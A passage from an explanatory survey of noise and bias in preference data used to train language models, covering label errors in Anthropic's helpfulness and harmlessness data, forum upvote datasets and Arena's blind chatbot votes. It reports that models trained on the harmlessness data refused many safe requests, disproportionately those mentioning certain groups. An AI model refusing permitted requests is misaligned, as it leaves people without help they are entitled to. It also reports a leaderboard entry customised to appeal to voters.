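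| Mistake by the annotator | A user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks for other suggestions. The chosen answer keeps talking about board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question with little context | A user wants more places to visit in San Diego. The chosen answer suggests Legoland and the zoo, the rejected one shopping and craft beer. | 28% | 0% |
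| Different criteria | A user wants a program that reads books aloud. The chosen answer asks about budget and file format, while the rejected one names two products and breaks off mid-sentence. | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | A user who has just moved asks how to meet people. The chosen answer offers to find a service that can help, and the rejected one recites sociological research. A strict judge would call both useless, a lenient one might see a winner. | 37% | 0% |
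| Harmful suggestions in both answers | A user planning to rob a neighbour asks whether to go late at night. Both answers discuss how to do it. | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | A user explains the joke about why Six was afraid of Seven. Neither answer understands it. | 4% | 36% |

In the table, 94% of the low-agreement cases came from differences in taste, criteria or standards. More careful annotators would not remove these differences, and surveys such as PRISM, covered later, are designed to record them. The 2% in the first row is not the share of mistakes in the dataset, because the table leaves out obvious mistakes, where three careful people would agree that the rejected answer is better.

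The boundaries between the groups are not sharp. In the San Diego conversation, the assistant had already recommended the zoo one turn earlier, and the user with the books had just said that most were in EPUB format, so one could reasonably call both choices mistakes rather than matters of taste.

### When both answers are bad

In a forced choice, an annotator who finds both answers equally bad still has to click one, and the click is recorded as a preference. This adds random error if the annotator picks at random, and systematic error if they regularly go by a detail such as tone or length. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that behavioural scientists have known for sixty years that people give answers without holding an opinion, and argue that this is common on the questions of value that matter most for training.

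Anthropic partly addressed the problem of pairs with two bad answers. In its detailed instructions for the helpfulness task, it told annotators to choose a button near the middle if both answers had serious problems, and Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences. But these instructions were on a separate page, and a click one step further from the middle was recorded as a full win. Yeh and colleagues relabelled comparisons that had passed this filter and still found that both answers were bad in a quarter of them.

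However, random choices of this kind explain only a small part of the low agreement. Suppose that 25% of the pairs contain equally bad answers, and that both annotators and researchers choose between these at random. They will agree on half of these pairs, which contributes 12.5 percentage points. To reach 63% overall, they need to agree on about 67% of the remaining pairs, which they would do if each were right 79% of the time. If no pairs were chosen at random, each would need to be right 75% of the time to reach the same overall agreement.

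When both answers are bad, an annotator can still sincerely prefer one, such as a vague answer about burglary over a detailed one, but the label won't show that both were unacceptable. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the 42,000 chosen answers in the harmlessness data, with one researcher judging each conversation. They judged 43.7% of the answers harmful and another 44.5% harmless only because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or misunderstanding the request. The remaining 11.8% were what a developer would want, such as a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful.

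The task's design probably contributed to this result. Each conversation continued from the more harmful answer, so the model was often already cooperating when the next two answers appeared. In the burglary example, it had earlier suggested picking the lock with a paperclip.

A harmful "chosen" answer does limited damage as long as training uses only the difference between the two answers. But developers often train a model to imitate the chosen answers first, which treats every one as a good example. Chehbouni and colleagues included this step before applying DPO to three small, older models that had no extensive safety training. Models trained only on the helpfulness data refused at most 1.4% of unsafe requests, while those trained on the full dataset refused between 44% and 63%. The latter also refused 16% to 34% of safe requests, up from about 0.1%. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of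 the answers from one of them, GPT-2 Large, which often apologised for not understanding the question. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they may have counted some of these apologies as refusals.

The choice of topics also affected refusals. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data, and "old" and "young" less often. After training on both, GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. When the researchers removed all conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 such terms, GPT-2 Large's refusals of safe requests fell from 34% to 23%. Refusals fell less in a second model and rose slightly in the third. A model can learn to associate such terms with refusal even if every label is correct.

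### How many labels are wrong?

Three papers use models to look for errors on a larger scale. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares the labels with the scores of ten reward models. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to relabel the pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags a label when a classifier confidently predicts a different one.

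| Study | Items checked | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bai and colleagues | About 320 pairs | Anthropic researchers | 37% disagreement |
| Yeh and colleagues | 160 pairs | Majority of three lab members | 25% reversed, 25% "both bad" |
| Wang and colleagues | The training pairs | Average of ten reward models | About 25% reversed |
| Liu and colleagues | 76,256 training pairs | GPT-4, asked four times | 27% reversed, 3% undecided |
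| Pan and colleagues | 321,600 samples | Cleanlab | 39% flagged |

Wang and colleagues trained their ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged this gap across the models. In about a quarter of the pairs the average gap was negative, meaning the rejected answer scored higher even though the models had been trained on the opposite label. The researchers then had GPT-4 judge a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps and on only 16% of the 500 with the most negative ones. Where the gap was close to zero, it agreed on 54%, barely better than chance. In one such pair, where either label would be reasonable, a user wants help with a running routine, and one answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in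 while the other asks what kind of program.

Liu and colleagues counted a label as reversed if GPT-4 preferred the rejected answer at least three times out of four. If GPT-4 and the annotators made independent errors, disagreement on 27% of the pairs would again correspond to an error rate of only 16% for each. GPT-4 also answered a different question, because the researchers told it to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas each annotator had judged only one of them. The prompt template always put the chosen answer first, so any tendency of GPT-4 to favour the first or second position would distort the result, however often the researchers repeated the question.

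In Anthropic's test data, GPT-4 reversed 23% of the helpfulness labels in the base batch, 30% in the rejection-sampling batch and 42% in the online batch. The increase is more likely to have come from better models, which produced pairs of good answers that were harder to tell apart, than from annotators becoming careless. Bai and colleagues thought that the annotators' quality had probably improved, and their own reward models were also less accurate when both answers had high scores.

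The 39% from Pan and colleagues is a poor estimate of how many pairs have the wrong winner. It covers 321,600 samples, twice the number of pairs, and their method scores answers one at a time, so they seem to have treated every chosen answer as good and every rejected answer as bad. If so, Cleanlab would flag a good answer that lost to a better one, and a bad answer that beat a worse one, although the annotator was right both times. The results for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 48% of SHP, which consists of comparisons between forum comments, but only 1% to 6% of each of three datasets for which Pan and colleagues could use ratings of individual answers.

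Even in pairwise comparisons, a label that conflicts with a reward model is not necessarily wrong, because under Bradley-Terry annotators sometimes choose the lower-scoring answer. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on the helpfulness data were very well calibrated, which means that annotators went against the scores about as often as the formula predicts.

Reward models also learn the annotators' biases. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on comparisons written by people, and its three most confident errors were all of the same kind. In the worst one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing, and the other gives a fluent explanation with wrong numbers. The reward model strongly preferred the second. An annotator who correctly chose the first would appear to have made an error, and averaging ten models trained on the same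 data would probably not help, because they would share the bias. Wrong labels can also go unnoticed when a model has learned them from its training data, because its preferences then match them. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), which compares cleaning methods, therefore describes a negative gap only as a sign of a "possible" mislabel.

The uncertainty affects research that uses the dataset to test methods against noise. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, treats the original labels as having 0% noise and flips some of them to create versions with 20% and 40%. If a quarter of the original labels were already wrong and the flips were random, the three versions would have error rates of 25%, 35% and 45%. The experiment would then cover a much narrower range of noise than the paper reports and include no clean data.

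## Forum upvotes as preferences: Reddit and Stack Exchange

Anthropic paid people to make its comparisons, but internet forums already hold many millions of judgements that people made for their own reasons. Readers can vote comments up or down on Reddit, which consists of topic-based forums called subreddits. They can do the same with answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow. To make a preference pair, a developer treats the question as the prompt, takes two replies with different scores and labels the higher-scoring one "chosen". However, the voters voted on one reply at a time, may never have seen the other, and could see how popular each one already was.

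### The timing rule in the Stanford data

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues released in 2023, contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits. They chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions and value answers that are helpful and have some objective basis. A quarter of the pairs are about cooking and baking, and under 2% come from the subreddit for medical questions. The dataset's creators ask users to cite Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta's *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), which is about measuring how hard a dataset is for a given model.

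A comment's score on Reddit is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Early comments can collect votes from everyone who opens the page afterwards, so a high score may reflect long exposure. SHP therefore includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment appeared no earlier than the other one. (The dataset's list of criteria gives this rule backwards, but the explanation and the data fields make the intention clear.)

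Suppose that 1,000 people read a question. Comment A appears immediately, and 12% of the readers upvote it, which gives it a score of 121. Comment B appears after 800 readers have left, and 30% of the remaining 200 upvote it, for a score of 61. Scores alone would make A the chosen answer, although the people who saw B liked it much more. The rule discards this pair because A is both older and higher-scoring. If B had scored higher than A despite appearing later, the rule would have kept the pair, with B as the chosen answer.

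The rule also discards every pair in which the older comment won because it was better. The chosen comment is always the newer one, so if latecomers tend to correct or add to what others have written, a reward model may learn to treat that as a sign of quality. The rule corrects for time but not for position on the page. Early downvotes can push an older comment out of sight, which gives the newer one a larger audience.

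### Stack Exchange votes as a first stage of training

Anthropic had already used forum votes on a larger scale. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each Stack Exchange answer a score of

log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest integer, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer.

Answers with a negative vote count scored −1. The researchers sampled two answers with different scores from each question to get 5.8 million training pairs. An answer with 3 upvotes scores 2 and one with 10 scores 3, so they can form a pair, but answers with 100 and 110 upvotes both score 7 and can't be paired. Because of the logarithm, the ratio between the vote counts matters more than the difference, and acceptance raises the score about as much as doubling the votes.

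Askell and colleagues added 1.1 million pairs from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that had reversed suspected vandalism. They trained reward models on all of these pairs before training them on much smaller datasets, such as OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. The earlier training clearly improved the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters when they had only 500 pairs from the final task, but it helped less when they had 5,000.

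The preparation worked better when the researchers replaced the ranking with separate judgements, labelling the winner of each pair good and the loser bad. This raised average accuracy on the final tasks by a further 5 points with 500 pairs and by 2 points with 5,000. Their explanation is that a model that has learned a forum's detailed ranking must partly unlearn it when the new task has different standards. In an artificial test with 676 symbols, preparing a model on a badly scrambled order was indeed worse than not preparing it at all.

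Reward models first trained only to predict which reply had won more votes did better initially than models that skipped this stage, but fell behind them when both had more data from the final task. Askell and colleagues suspected that the vote-trained models had picked up trivial features such as length. The problem disappeared when the models also learned to imitate the winning replies.

Public datasets of this kind have since grown. *StackExchange Paired* contains over 10 million pairs, and *SHP-2*, the successor to SHP, has 4.8 million from Reddit and Stack Exchange.

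### What a vote records

Scores are public, so each vote can influence the next. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in a five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, published in *Science* in 2013 and described by MIT News. They randomly gave some of the 101,281 comments an artificial positive rating, gave others a negative one and left the rest alone. The next reader was 32% more likely to rate a comment favourably if it had received the positive rating. These comments ended up with average ratings 25% higher than the untouched ones and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. The artificial negative ratings attracted more negative votes, but also more positive votes from readers who seemed to be correcting them, and the two effects cancelled out.

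In his summary of the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), Taylor writes that the team found little evidence that the artificial ratings attracted a different kind of voter. At least some of the effect therefore came from readers changing their opinions. Positive ratings led to more positive ratings on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on IT, economics, general news or "fun". Technical forums may be less affected, although the experiment covered only one site.

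So chance can decide which of two equally good comments counts as better in preference data. If both would otherwise have scored 40, an early upvote for one raises its score to about 50 on average. The error is random if the first voters are arbitrary, but if they tend to favour jokes or a confident tone, later voters will amplify that preference. The timing rule does not prevent this, since the early vote can go to the newer comment. The Stanford researchers therefore warn that independent votes might have produced different labels.

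Net scores also hide disagreement. *CommunityBench* (2026) gives the example of a comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes and another with 100 and 95. Both have a net score of 5, although 67% of voters upvoted the first and only 51% the second. The paper proposes estimating each comment's upvotes and downvotes from its score and the share of upvotes on the whole post. But comments with the same score under the same post get the same estimate, so the method could not distinguish the two in the example if they appeared together.

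Voters in different communities reward different things. *PrefPalette* (2025), which estimates how much attributes of a comment matter in different subreddits, found that sarcasm and directness count for a lot in r/MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories about following bad orders to the letter. Askell and colleagues limited their Reddit data to 50 subreddits they considered high-quality, but these included r/Showerthoughts and r/mildlyinteresting, where a joke may well beat an informative reply. *LitBench* (2025) explicitly targets popularity by asking models to predict which of two stories would get more upvotes, and one of its prompts lists clever twists and emotional impact among the things Reddit users like.

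None of this guarantees accuracy. The Stanford researchers say the chosen comment in SHP isn't necessarily the more factual one, and most comments cite no sources. r/AskHistorians, where moderators expect citations, is an exception. The losing answer may also be correct. In one Stack Exchange pair, a user asks whether every continuous function on the rational numbers extends continuously to the real numbers. The answer with 16 votes gives a counterexample. The one with 6 votes opens with a misleading "Yes" but then correctly states when such an extension exists.

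### Filters for forum data

Some problems in forum data are easier to fix. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a dataset of stories from r/WritingPrompts, where users write fiction in response to a prompt. Stories with a score of at least 10 count as good. Many of the low-scoring entries were notices that moderators had removed a submission. The researchers deleted 1,957 of these, since a model could have classified them correctly just by recognising the notice. Near-duplicates made up 42.6% of an earlier version of the dataset. High-scoring stories were also 1.3 times as long as low-scoring ones before the researchers balanced the two groups within each range of lengths.

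Another problem with the fixed threshold is that a mediocre story under a popular prompt can easily reach 10 points. Among prompts with several stories, knowing the prompt removed 48% of the uncertainty about a story's label, although a good part of that reduction would be due to chance because there were fewer than three stories per prompt on average. SHP and the Stack Exchange datasets avoid the problem by comparing only replies to the same post.

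| Filter | Example | What it repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum score | SHP requires 10 points for a post and 2 for each comment | Comments that hardly anyone has judged |
| Score ratio | SHP's creators suggest training on pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score | Narrow wins that a few stray votes could reverse |
| Limit per post | SHP takes at most 50 comments per post, and *StackExchange Paired* at most 10 pairs per question | Popular posts that dominate the data, and overfitting to comments that appear in many pairs |
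| Length | The r/WritingPrompts data has equal numbers of high and low scorers in each range of lengths | Models that learn to favour long text |
| Removed posts and duplicates | The r/WritingPrompts data excludes removal notices and near-duplicates | Labels that a model can predict from a notice or from memory |
| Authorship | SHP excludes comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who wrote the post | Votes that depend on who wrote the comment |
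| Edited posts | SHP excludes them | Comments that replied to an earlier version of the question |

Fifty comments can still form up to 1,225 pairs, so SHP's creators also suggest limiting the number of pairs per post. In their test on cooking questions, a model trained on at most five pairs per post, all with a score ratio of at least two, was better at predicting preferences between comments with closer scores than a model trained on all the data. They applied both filters at once, so the test doesn't show which one helped.

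### How well votes predict other judgements

Models trained on SHP predict about 72% of the votes in its test data. The accuracy of *SteamSHP-Large*, a reward model from the same team, ranged from 67% on baking to 82% on social science, although the social science test had fewer than 200 pairs. Models trained on one subreddit did poorly on unrelated ones.

A more important test is whether forum votes predict judgements made elsewhere. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and compared the results with ArmoRM, an existing open-source reward model. The table shows how often each model picked the preferred or correct answer in four tests, where guessing would give 50%. The first test uses blind votes between chatbots, which the next section covers.

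| Training data | Blind chatbot votes | Questions with checkable answers | GPT-4 judgements, partly checked by people | RewardBench, a mixed test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 84.4% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 59.5% | 77.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| ArmoRM's own data | 60.2% | 64.3% | 72.3% | 89.8% |

The Stack Exchange model was the best of the forum models on every test and came close to ArmoRM or beat it. For comparison, Athene-70B, a reward model ten times larger, predicted 66.4% of the chatbot votes. The Reddit model was barely better than chance on those votes, but it was trained on random pairs of replies with different net votes, chosen without a timing rule. A model trained on Reddit pairs selected the way SHP's were might do better.

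A model trained only on mathematics questions from Stack Exchange predicted 62.9% of the chatbot votes, so what it learned applies beyond mathematics. The poor transfer between subreddits doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the Stanford researchers tested models on another community's votes, which depend partly on local customs.

The size of the winning margin also mattered less than the advice on score ratios would suggest. Training on Stack Exchange pairs with a gap of only one or two votes gave 63.1% on the chatbot votes, against 62.5% for gaps of 11 or more, but scored about five points lower on RewardBench. These results are compatible with the advice on ratios, since a win by two votes to one is a small gap but a ratio of two.

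Wang, Lin and colleagues then trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. With more data, the models got steadily better at detecting planted errors and irrelevant answers, and the largest also got better at recognising correct ones. But they did not get better at predicting the chatbot votes, partly because chatbot voters often preferred longer answers while the models came to rely less on length. Early in training, a model picked the winner in 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of those where the shorter one had, and the second figure rose as training continued. After a correction for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, but more training data still didn't help.

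Forum data was most useful when other data was scarce, as Askell and colleagues had found. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, with and without forum training beforehand. The forum training raised its accuracy on chatbot votes from 63.3% to 64.9%, and on a test with well-written but wrong answers from 78.9% to 86.6%. When they fine-tuned on 800,000 comparisons instead, the gains were only 0.6 and 2.3 points. In Alibaba's own RLHF, the forum training raised a model's score on an internal coding test from 56.6 to 64.5, and on creative writing from 73.5 to 78.1.

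The researchers also tried dropping pairs in which a strong reward model scored the losing answer higher. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4% for Quora, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for Stack Exchange. Models trained only on the dropped Stack Exchange pairs had almost exactly reversed preferences and scored 16% to 20% on RewardBench. The researchers argued that such votes are genuine preferences and not noise, but the reversal would have occurred either way. The filter selects pairs in which the votes contradict the reward model, so training on them teaches a model the opposite of the reward model's preferences, even if every vote was an accident. The small benefit of filtering Stack Exchange doesn't show whether the votes were genuine either, since random errors and sincere minority tastes would both leave most of the ordering intact.

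## Blind votes between two chatbots: Arena

Arena is a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. Forum-trained models predicted these votes only moderately well. The site opened in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena and later used the name LMArena. By October 2024, visitors had cast over two million votes, and AI companies were citing its leaderboard as proof of their models' quality. Voters compare two answers directly and can't see how anyone else voted, which removes two of the main problems with Reddit scores. But they are untrained volunteers, and nobody tells them what to look for.

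### How a vote works

A visitor types a prompt, and two models answer it side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, declare a tie, mark both as bad or leave without voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names immediately after the vote and ignores votes cast once the names are visible. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 English-language votes. The left answer won 34% of them and the right answer 35%, while 17% were ties and 15% were "both bad".

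The last option, "both bad", lets voters reject both answers, which Anthropic's annotators could only hint at by clicking near the middle of the scale. Users of the data can easily lose this information. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller site modelled on Arena that uses Arena's scoring method. It counts "both bad" as half a win for each side, exactly as it counts a tie. *Arena 140K*, the Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry for one of Arena's datasets, treats it as a loss for both. Fradkin and colleagues keep it as a separate outcome, so they can estimate how readily users reject both answers to different kinds of prompt.

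Visitors can continue the conversation after a vote. Arena then picks two new models and shows both of them the winning answer as part of the conversation so far. About 70% of the votes that Arena (2025) analysed were the first in their conversation, and the longest conversation contained 118 votes. In later rounds a model often continues from another model's text, which affects the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often in later rounds than in the first, while Google's Gemini models won less often. The drop for Gemini models was smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model.

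In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that gave the earlier answers. Arena now estimates both biases along with the models' scores and corrects for them.

### From votes to a leaderboard

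Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, but gives each language model one score, whereas a reward model scores each answer. It scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead means winning 51%. Many models are within a few points of each other, so a large change in rank can reflect a tiny difference in how often people prefer a model. Arena now publishes, next to each rank, the best and worst positions that the statistical uncertainty allows.

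Nearly every prompt on Arena gets a single vote, so the voters' reliability can't be estimated from how often they agree with each other. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang et al., 2024), the paper that introduced the site, reported that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. That is reassuring about the early votes, but the site, its users and the models have all changed since.

### The released datasets

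Arena has published several samples of its votes. One contains 55,000 votes on answers from 64 models. Another has about 100,000 votes from June to August 2024, and a third has about 140,000 from April to July 2025, though the catalogue entry for the third lists 128,287 comparisons between 53 models. Each record in the 2025 set contains the prompt, both answers, the models' names, the vote and any earlier turns of the conversation, along with counts of words and formatting marks and a label for the type of task. The prompts are in over 100 languages, and slightly more than half are in English.

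A developer who needs preference pairs has to leave out ties and "both bad" votes, which make up about three votes in ten. The rest look like any other pairs of chosen and rejected answers. In May 2024, LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, offered $100,000 in prizes for predicting how Arena users would vote, and suggested that the contest could be one of the best tests for reward models (LMSYS, 2024).

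The voters' questions are more varied than those a few dozen contractors would write, but they aren't representative of how people use AI. Arena attracts many software developers and people who enjoy testing models with puzzles. In a released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* but none mentioned Chaucer.

### Screening volunteers

OpenAI could dismiss an annotator who often disagreed with its researchers. Arena has no correct votes to check its users against, and they can leave at any time, so it mostly screens for suspicious behaviour that it can detect without judging the chatbots' answers. It uses bot detection, limits how many votes can come from one IP address in a day, and compares each user's voting pattern with past patterns.

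In July 2025 Arena strengthened two further filters. One limits the number of votes on the most common prompts and removes about 10% of all votes. The other removes less than 4%, from conversations in which the user tried to identify a model, for example by asking its name, since a vote is no longer blind if this works. In September 2025 Arena began excluding users whose votes seemed statistically arbitrary, and in January 2026 it started applying its filters more consistently. The January changes barely affected the rankings, which suggests that the remaining bad votes had mostly cancelled out or that the filters still missed them.

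RSI Arena used a stricter check. The project aimed to test whether AI agents could train useful chatbots, and in October 2026 visitors voted on the results, both online and at a conference on language models. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the voter had had enough time to read both answers, and they discarded every vote from browsers that mostly failed this test. They also removed other noisy votes and votes by the organisers. This left 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77%) in the first round and 1,319 of 1,444 (91%) in a second.

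Huang and colleagues also mixed in comparisons where one answer was off-topic, and voters chose correctly in 100 of the 102. But people can spot an off-topic answer at a glance, so this doesn't show that they read the answers carefully in the other comparisons. The time limit is a stricter check, although it only shows that someone could have read the answers.

### What careless votes do

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much careless voting could distort the ranking. They assumed that the 55,000 released votes gave the true ranking, then replaced some of them with random votes. With 10% random votes, one of the three models they tracked rose from 39th place to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st.

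These shifts reflect how close the models were more than any lasting damage to the scores. Random votes at this rate flip only 5% of the labels, so a model that should win 70% of the time would still win 68% of the time. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the votes, so their scores were already imprecise. With more votes, the original order should largely return.

Zhao and colleagues also explain why careless votes are hard to find. They gave four computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to rate answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students' agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, depending on which models and which quality they were judging. If careful people disagree this much, an unusual vote is poor evidence of carelessness. Researchers have also shown that coordinated votes, which do not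 cancel out, can change the rankings.

### Estimating how attentive a user is

A user's whole voting record can reveal more than a single vote. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers, usually from the same model, and asks which they prefer. For services like this, *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes taking the answers from two models of different quality. Attentive users should then pick the better model's answers more often, while someone who clicks at random will pick them half the time.

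Let μ be the share of comparisons that a fully attentive user would award to the better model, and let η be the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1. The probability that the user picks the better model's answer is

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

If μ is 70%, a fully attentive user picks the better model 70% of the time, and one whose attentiveness η is 0.5 does so 60% of the time. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness is distributed across users, until the estimates settle. The developer then trains only on votes from users whose estimated attentiveness is above a chosen level. Cai and Li prove that the estimated distribution approaches the true one as the numbers of users and votes per user grow, and they report better training results after filtering.

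The method requires an estimate of μ, because a fully attentive user with a μ of 60% votes for the better model as often as a user with an η of 0.2 and a μ of 100%. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts judge a few tens of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, so the filter could easily be too strict or too lenient. In their main analysis, they also assume that μ is the same for everyone. Someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would then look careless, and the filter would remove votes that reflect a difference of taste along with random ones.

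Judging one person also takes many votes. If μ is 70%, an attentive user who casts 40 votes will pick the better model 28 times on average, and a random clicker 20 times. A cut-off at 25 would still misclassify about one in ten of each group. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* reports around 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses in Arena's first three months, which is fewer than three per address on average. The method therefore suits a chatbot with regular users better than a website that most people visit briefly.

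### Length, formatting and the adjustment for style

Even attentive voters can share a bias, and Arena's voters like long, heavily formatted answers. In the first round of RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Longer answers may win because they are more useful, because they look more thorough, or because better models happen to write more.

LMSYS (2024) introduced a statistical adjustment in August 2024 to separate style from content. It covers four features: the length of the answer and the numbers of headings, list items and passages in bold. For each feature, the method takes the difference between the two answers and divides it by their sum. Answers of 600 and 200 tokens give (600 − 200)/800, or 0.5, and so do answers of 300 and 100. The method then rescales these values so that a typical difference counts as 1, and adds them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

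P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄])).

Here a and b are the scores of the two models, each z is the difference in one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that feature attracts votes. The computer estimates the scores and the γ values together. The adjusted scores predict how often each model would win if the two answers had the same length and formatting.

The table gives an answer's estimated chance of winning when it has one standard deviation more of one feature than the other answer, the models are equally good, and the other features are the same. The estimates are based on the γ values that Huang and colleagues report.

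| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 56% | 54% | 60% |
| List items | 51% | 57% | 56% |
| Headings | 51% | 50% | 53% |
| Bold passages | 50% | 56% | 50% |

In Arena's votes, length mattered far more than formatting. The RSI Arena estimates are much less certain because they come from only about 800 and 1,100 votes. In RSI Arena's first round, the longer answer's chance of winning could have been anywhere from slightly below 50% to 59%. The advantage of longer answers in the table is also much smaller than the 72% suggests, probably because longer answers often had more lists and came from better models.

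The adjustment reordered the leaderboard considerably. Arena found that two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose. The adjusted ranking has been the default since May 2025. In August 2025 Arena switched the adjustment off for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

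The correction is reasonable for comparing models, but when a question needs a long answer, it may remove some of the credit that the answer deserves. It also ignores features that nobody has counted, such as flattery or a confident tone. More importantly for training, it changes the scores but not the votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on the released votes has to correct for length separately.

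Voters respond to accuracy as well as style. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model score each answer for accuracy, and found that accuracy influenced votes more than any other feature they measured. They also found that users differ widely in how much they care about accuracy, length and tables, so a single γ for length averages over people who want more detail and people who want less.

The second round of RSI Arena is an example of training on such votes. Each of the ten AI agents received the votes on its own chatbot and had three days to improve it. After adjustment for style, eight of the ten chatbots scored closer to the reference, a version trained by the chip company Nvidia, and the median gain was 28 points. The largest gain was 172 points, for a chatbot whose median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Some of that gain was probably a real improvement, since 61 tokens is too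 short for many questions, but the style adjustment may be inaccurate for such a large change in length. Gains in the votes were unrelated to gains on standard tests of ability.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Because a high rank is valuable, companies have a reason to build models that appeal to Arena's voters in particular. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models and argued that Arena's rules made this much easier for a few large companies. Both sides of the dispute had a stake in it, since several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to AI developers.

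Their first complaint was that companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores and publish only the version they chose. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. If a company picks the version with the highest score, it is selecting partly for luck with voters.

To demonstrate this, they entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but a company would benefit from that noise by choosing the highest of several scores. With margins of error like those in the experiment, the best of 27 identical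 copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

The size of the benefit is harder to establish. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points with 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points with 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary in quality, which the researchers chose. Arena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and this gain would disappear as new votes arrived. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of the time, so luck alone can move a model several places but can't make a weak model look strong.

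More votes don't remove real differences between versions. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps companies find their best model, but the best model for Arena's voters may not be the best for other users. In April 2025, the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard turned out not to be the one Meta had released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference".

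The second complaint was about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly available weights had received 29.7% between them. Another 41 models with fully open code and data had received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the total. The paper's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena also said it showed the best models more often because users preferred this.

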